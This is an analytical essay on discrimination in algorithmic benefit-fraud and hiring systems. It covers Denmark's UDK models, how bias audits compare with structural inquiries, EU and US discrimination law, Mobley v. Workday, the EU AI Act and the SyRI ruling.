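Selecting families for investigation at equal rates spreads the debts evenly without reducing them. A proportionate recovery rule removes nearly all the debt, but foreign families still face twice as many investigations. A bias audit would have found the unequal investigation rates if the auditor had data on nationality, but someone had to read the recovery rules to find that they were disproportionate.

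### "Atypical" lives in Denmark

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), which pays benefits to about 2.4 million people. UDK had around 60 algorithms by 2019, and Amnesty obtained redacted documents on four of them. One of the four, "Really Single", checks parents and pensioners who receive extra money because they live without a partner. It repeatedly divides claimants by features such as the size of their homes and households and flags those who differ most from everyone else.

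Officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which most people would find odd. But what counts as unusual also depends on culture and income. A 2022 Danish study found that 3 per cent of older people in the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. A model that treats rare households as suspicious could therefore disadvantage these groups even if it doesn't use ethnicity.

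Amnesty International could not establish whether the algorithms treated groups unequally, because UDK refused to release data for a bias test. UDK said that it held no demographic data and that it overwrote old risk classifications. It disclosed that 54 per cent of the "Really Single" cases opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. For another algorithm, "Model Abroad", Fortune (2024) reported that 90 per cent of cases involved no fraud. Both rates of fruitless investigation are high, but without figures for each group they are not evidence of unequal treatment.

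According to the documents on "Model Abroad", UDK uses the model to find people who may have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. The model uses citizenship as an input and gives priority to people with stronger ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. UDK replied that citizenship carries little weight and that it follows up only on people who also have weak ties to Denmark. The documents prove that nationality plays a part, but they don't show how many people it affects.

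Amnesty's interviews cover more than algorithms. A man whose wife had moved into a nursing home said his municipality wanted to register the couple as separated after 46 years of marriage. Another participant, who has a disability, compared living under such scrutiny to "sitting at the end of the gun". In the full study, he is describing monitoring by human municipal officials, which predates UDK's algorithms. Amnesty's press release announcing the study put a version of his words beside criticism of AI tools, so readers could easily attribute his fear to an algorithm.

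Other findings concern people whom no audit of a fraud model would include. Claimants normally apply online with a digital identity, but seven of 25 caseworkers surveyed at women's shelters said that women there lacked the technology to apply. Reading the benefit law also showed that a family gets full child benefit only if a parent has lived or worked in Denmark for six of the past ten years, which excludes many refugees from the full amount. The government says the rule complies with its human rights obligations.

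### Weaknesses of the method, and replies

Structural inquiries rarely say how much harm is too much. Amnesty writes that UDK "must ensure false positives do not occur", but no method of checking benefits could meet that standard, since even random checks and neighbours' tips sometimes lead to innocent people. Some findings need no threshold. If citizenship should never count as a sign of fraud, one model that uses it justifies a complaint. The thresholds that auditors use, such as the four-fifths rule, are also judgements. But an agency choosing between two imperfect ways of checking claims still needs to know how often each goes wrong.

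A structural inquiry has difficulty comparing a system with its human alternative. A former head of a Danish citizens' service told Amnesty that, before UDK existed, his staff had debated whether a divorced couple were really single, because they lived in the same building, shared an old car and ate together twice a week. Officials evidently had trouble judging unusual families before algorithms were involved. Such an account can describe the old process vividly, but it cannot show whether the algorithm made mistaken suspicions more or less common. That requires counting, which is how Amsterdam found out about its caseworkers' bias.

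An investigator can also choose evidence that suits her theory. Van Schie and colleagues present a table of eight Dutch government systems as a sign of deep institutional racism, but it lists only systems already known to discriminate. The table would be more persuasive if it also gave the number of systems that had been examined and cleared. Their choice of 14 indicators out of 315 raises a similar doubt. Amnesty found its interviewees largely through campaigning and support organisations, which are likely to know people with bad experiences. It had a good reason to do so, because many people were too afraid of the authorities to talk. A random sample may be impossible in those conditions, but researchers can still state in advance how they will select evidence, and look for cases that contradict their theory.

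The remaining objection is that the method does not isolate what the technology contributes. Supporters of the discrimination approach often answer that isolating it is the wrong aim. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's researchers write that "technology cannot be divorced from the institutions that produce and deploy it", and Peña Gangadharan and Niklas had urged researchers to decentre technology for similar reasons. They are right about responsibility. The Dutch tax authorities chose both the model and the recovery rules, so dividing the blame between the model and the rules does not excuse anyone.

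A reformer asks instead what would change if the institution dropped the tool. Rotterdam had also selected people through themed investigations, for example of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. Stopping the scores may therefore have helped migrant mothers a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the city chose people afterwards. To find out, someone would have to compare investigations before and after the change. They could do this without believing that technology exists apart from institutions, and interviews could then help explain the result.

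### Which harms each inquiry finds

The table covers cases from this section and earlier ones. Where nobody carried out one kind of inquiry, the entry is a judgement about what that inquiry would probably have found.

| Harm | Bias audit | Structural inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's higher scores for migrant mothers | Found | Partly found: the categories were a warning, but gave no size |
| Rotterdam's reliance on data from only 52 people under 27 | Found | Missed |
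| The long history of suspicion towards such mothers | Missed | Found, though its influence on Rotterdam's developers is uncertain |
| Foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion in Dutch childcare benefits | Partly found: it would show a gap, but not the officials' manual searches | Found |
| Repayment of a whole benefit over a small omission | Missed | Found |
| Unequal suspicion of migrant households in Denmark | Missed: UDK held no demographic data | Partly found: a plausible cause, but no rates |
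| Women in Danish shelters who could not apply online | Missed: they are not in the records | Partly found: a small survey of caseworkers |
| Fear and humiliation under scrutiny | Missed | Partly found: clear accounts, but no measure of how common they are |
| Amsterdam caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals | Found | Partly found: claimants' advocates alleged discrimination, but did not measure it |
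| Women's lower chance of being shortlisted for full-time jobs in Barcelona | Found | Missed |

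## Which description courts and regulators can act on

To win in court, an immigrant in the invented city has to show that a particular defendant broke a legal rule, and ask for a remedy the court can order. The findings of an audit or a structural inquiry are not enough on their own.

### Proving indirect discrimination

If an algorithmic system uses only neutral features, a person it harms would have to claim indirect discrimination. Courts in the United States and the EU ask similar questions about such claims, but they differ on who has to prove what.

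| Question | US employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a disparity? | The claimant shows that a particular practice affects groups differently | The claimant presents facts that suggest a particular disadvantage |
| Is it justified? | The employer shows that the practice is a business necessity | The defendant shows a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | The claimant proves that one would serve the employer's purpose | The defendant shows that it had no milder way to achieve its aim |

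Statistics can matter at every stage. The applicant would start with the false positive rates of 27 and 10 per cent, and the city would reply with the number of mistakes its investigations uncover. An alternative has to perform well on both measures. If foreign documents cause most of the wrongful flags, she could propose that a trained clerk check those documents before anyone opens an investigation. Under the American rules she would have to prove that this works about as well, while under the European ones the city would have to explain why it could not adopt her proposal.

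In the United States, a plaintiff who challenges a large model faces a heavy burden because, as Cen and colleagues point out, a judge may refuse her access to both the company's data and its model on the grounds that they are trade secrets.

### Why software cannot decide a European case

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU equality law depends too much on context for a program to apply it. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and what evidence to accept. The paper calls this "contextual equality" and argues that it is desirable because the law has to work in countries with different histories.

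Which groups a court compares can decide a case. The European Court of Justice rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. In *Maniero*, a man with a foreign law degree challenged a scholarship open only to people who had passed a German state exam. He lost his claim of ethnic discrimination because the people without the exam did not belong mainly to one ethnic group. The applicant in the invented city could face the same difficulty, since "immigrants" are not an ethnic group either. In *Parris*, the Court refused to recognise discrimination that arose only from a combination of age and sexual orientation, so European law can overlook the kind of combined disadvantage that Crenshaw identified in American cases.

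The Court also has not settled on one way to measure a gap. In *Seymour-Smith*, it considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The rule allowed 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women to claim, and the Court thought the difference too small to establish indirect discrimination. The ratio of those figures is 0.89, which would also satisfy the American four-fifths rule. But the British rule excluded 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men, so women were 38 per cent more likely to be excluded. In a Bavarian case about promotion, by contrast, the Court looked only at the people at a disadvantage, 87 per cent of whom were women, and found that enough to require a justification.

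Judges sometimes find discrimination without statistics. The Court thought it obvious that women were disadvantaged by a German rule favouring job applicants who had done military service, which was compulsory only for men. It has also said that claimants may establish indirect discrimination "by any means", which allows them to use the documents and testimony that a structural inquiry collects. But algorithms rarely discriminate so visibly, and a woman who never sees a job advertisement may not know that she has anything to complain about.

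For this reason Wachter and colleagues want courts to have a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It begins with a subtraction:

disparity = group's share of the people with the bad outcome − its share of the people without it

The next step is to repeat the calculation within sets of people who are alike in some relevant respect, then average the results, weighted by the size of each set. Among the invented city's 140 applicants with faultless files, immigrants were 16 of the 24 people flagged (67 per cent) and 44 of the 116 not flagged (38 per cent), a disparity of 29 percentage points. If, as before, the program wrongly flagged only people with foreign documents, the disparity disappears within that set, because immigrants were two-thirds of both those flagged (16 of 24) and those not flagged (24 of 36).

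Wachter and colleagues leave it to the judge to decide whether foreign documents are a fair reason for suspicion. They have a convincing case against software that certifies its own legality, but not against measurement. They also recognise that flexible law can help a discriminator, who may choose whichever metric looks best. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds a related problem, that judges and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

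### Metrics that preserve existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness metrics by how they treat inequality in past data. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its target labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration are bias preserving. Statistical parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect model can fail it. Somebody then has to decide which differences to accept.

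They illustrate the danger with the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented A-level exams. It based grades partly on each school's earlier results, so an excellent pupil at a weak school could receive a lower grade than she deserved. The method disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions, but that did not address the reasons some schools had done worse for years.

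Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means removing disadvantages as well as treating people alike. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about individuals may therefore have to justify relying on the old labels. This requirement is useful, as the American health score shows. The score was well calibrated for cost, but asking why cost was the right target would have exposed the problem.

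However, the classification is a poor guide to which metric is better. If thorough inspections establish who made a mistake on a welfare form, a model that reproduces their results preserves an inequality but not an inspector's prejudice. A lottery satisfies statistical parity but may help nobody. Wachter and colleagues' reading of the law's purpose also goes further than a claimant can currently enforce. They acknowledge that European courts have not established a general duty to dismantle inequality.

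### Corrections that US law may forbid

Many corrections need data on race or sex, and US courts are suspicious of decisions that use it. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang warns that courts might therefore allow a biased model and forbid the corrected version. She traces the conflict to two principles. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently by race at all, while anti-subordination aims to reduce racial hierarchy, which may require considering race. Setting a separate threshold for each group can serve anti-subordination but violate anti-classification.

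In 2019 the US housing department proposed protecting some algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes. The final rule dropped this proposal, which would have rewarded "unawareness" (leaving out protected attributes), an approach computer scientists consider naive. Xiang reports that fear of liability already discourages companies from measuring bias.

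The conflict is real in hiring, where federal law has expressly barred employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. But it left employers free to consider how to design a fair test before giving it. Choosing a better target variable, as the researchers did with the health score, is therefore likely to be legally safer than changing scores by group.

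Xiang proposes letting developers use race to cancel effects that race has had on the data. She thinks this fits statutes that define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute. A court would have to accept a causal model of race, which Kohler-Hausmann and others dispute. Even then, a judge who opposes all racial classification might reject the proposal.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

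President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, 2025) and directs agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The law firm Ogletree lists similar rules from the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments between May and July 2026.

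These changes matter especially because private individuals could not enforce the old Title VI rules in court after the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. Only the agencies could, and several have now given up that power. The Justice Department acknowledges in its rule, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that statistics are still useful as evidence of intentional discrimination.

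Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers jobs. The Department of Justice's June 2026 press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, announced an opinion against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion would let employers defend a hiring practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. But as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains, the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims.

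The government is also withdrawing tools that help people detect disparities. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. It also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported a target of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

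This may help employers less than it seems. Ogletree points out that they would lose a recognised way to defend their tests, while applicants and state agencies could still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) adds that employers now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing for bias.

### Suing a software company

Much enforcement therefore depends on private claims, and *Mobley v. Workday* is a prominent test of whether they can hold a software vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success. He sued in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers who had delegated screening to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to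 join a collective age discrimination claim.

In June 2026 she also let claims under California law continue, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the company's headquarters in the state were a sufficient basis for those claims. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

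On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the disputed features, that each employer switches them on and configures them for itself, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group.

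Critics of debiasing have long said that outcomes depend on the institution as well as the software. Workday makes much the same argument in its defence. If the judge accepts it, applicants may have to sue hundreds of employers separately, and few applicants know which employer used which feature. If she rejects it, they will still have to show a disparity across many differently configured systems. An audit that pooled all the results could obscure the worst employers or make Workday appear responsible for employers' choices.

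State laws may make such cases easier to bring. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a substitute for protected attributes. California's October 2025 rules apply its employment discrimination law to automated tools, make employers keep the records for four years and treat bias testing as relevant evidence. Both states require more of employers than New York City, which requires them to publish an audit. Colorado's 2024 statute, as first passed, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but only the state attorney general could enforce it, and lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

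### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to look for bias before anyone complains. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and deciding who receives public benefits. Under Article 10, developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups, so developers have considerable freedom to decide when they have done enough.

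Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which European privacy law normally bars companies from using. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on and must delete them after correcting the bias. Developers do not need the exception for data on sex or age, which are not specially protected categories. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

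None of the high-risk duties is enforceable yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell notes that amendments agreed in May moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, regulators can fine companies, and people can request an explanation of some decisions. The Act gives wrongly rejected applicants no compensation, so they would still need to seek it through equality law or another legal claim.

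### Stopping a system on privacy grounds

A Dutch court stopped the fraud-detection system SyRI (System Risk Indication) without deciding whether it discriminated. SyRI let government bodies combine work, benefits, tax, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society organisations sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, as Galdón-Clavell recalls.

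The government had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people it scored could check how it worked. That secrecy would have blocked a statistical claim, but here it helped the claimants win. The court recognised a danger of discrimination, especially because officials used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, but it did not need to establish a disparity.

The ruling covered only the legislation behind SyRI, not risk scoring in general. Rotterdam kept ranking welfare recipients until 2021, and Amsterdam continued to develop Smart Check. A government could also publish its indicators and collect less data while still sending inspectors mainly to migrant families.

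### Finding a defendant and a remedy

A claim about social structure is harder to bring because no single defendant controls schools, housing, policing and work. Hoffmann's complaint that American courts look for individual culprits applies here, but a court needs to know whom it can order to act and what to order them to do. The judges in *Griggs* could stop the company from using its test, but a case against an employer did not let them repair the state's schools.

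A claimant can sometimes sue the state. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that the country had discriminated against Roma children by placing them in special schools on the basis of tests. According to figures cited by Wachter and colleagues, Roma made up 50 to 90 per cent of pupils in such classes but only about 2 per cent of the population. The claimants used statistics to prove a structural wrong, but the Court awarded them only €4,000 each, and segregation continued for years. Sandra Fredman, a legal scholar whom Wachter and colleagues discuss, argues that courts should order institutions to change as well as pay compensation. Italy and Ireland already require a losing defendant to remove the discriminatory practice.

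A numerical rule makes it much easier to identify breaches of that rule, but not other faults in a system. An employer, for example, can meet the four-fifths threshold with a test that has nothing to do with the job. Where the law sets no number, as in the AI Act, a developer may satisfy a regulator by thoroughly documenting a weak correction.

Another option, found in British law, is to require public bodies to investigate discrimination before a victim can prove it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant, Ed Bridges, did not have to show that the software was biased. In the invented city, a similar duty could force officials to test the program and ask why they were using it on immigrants. But a court might accept a careful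 investigation even if the city then changed very little.
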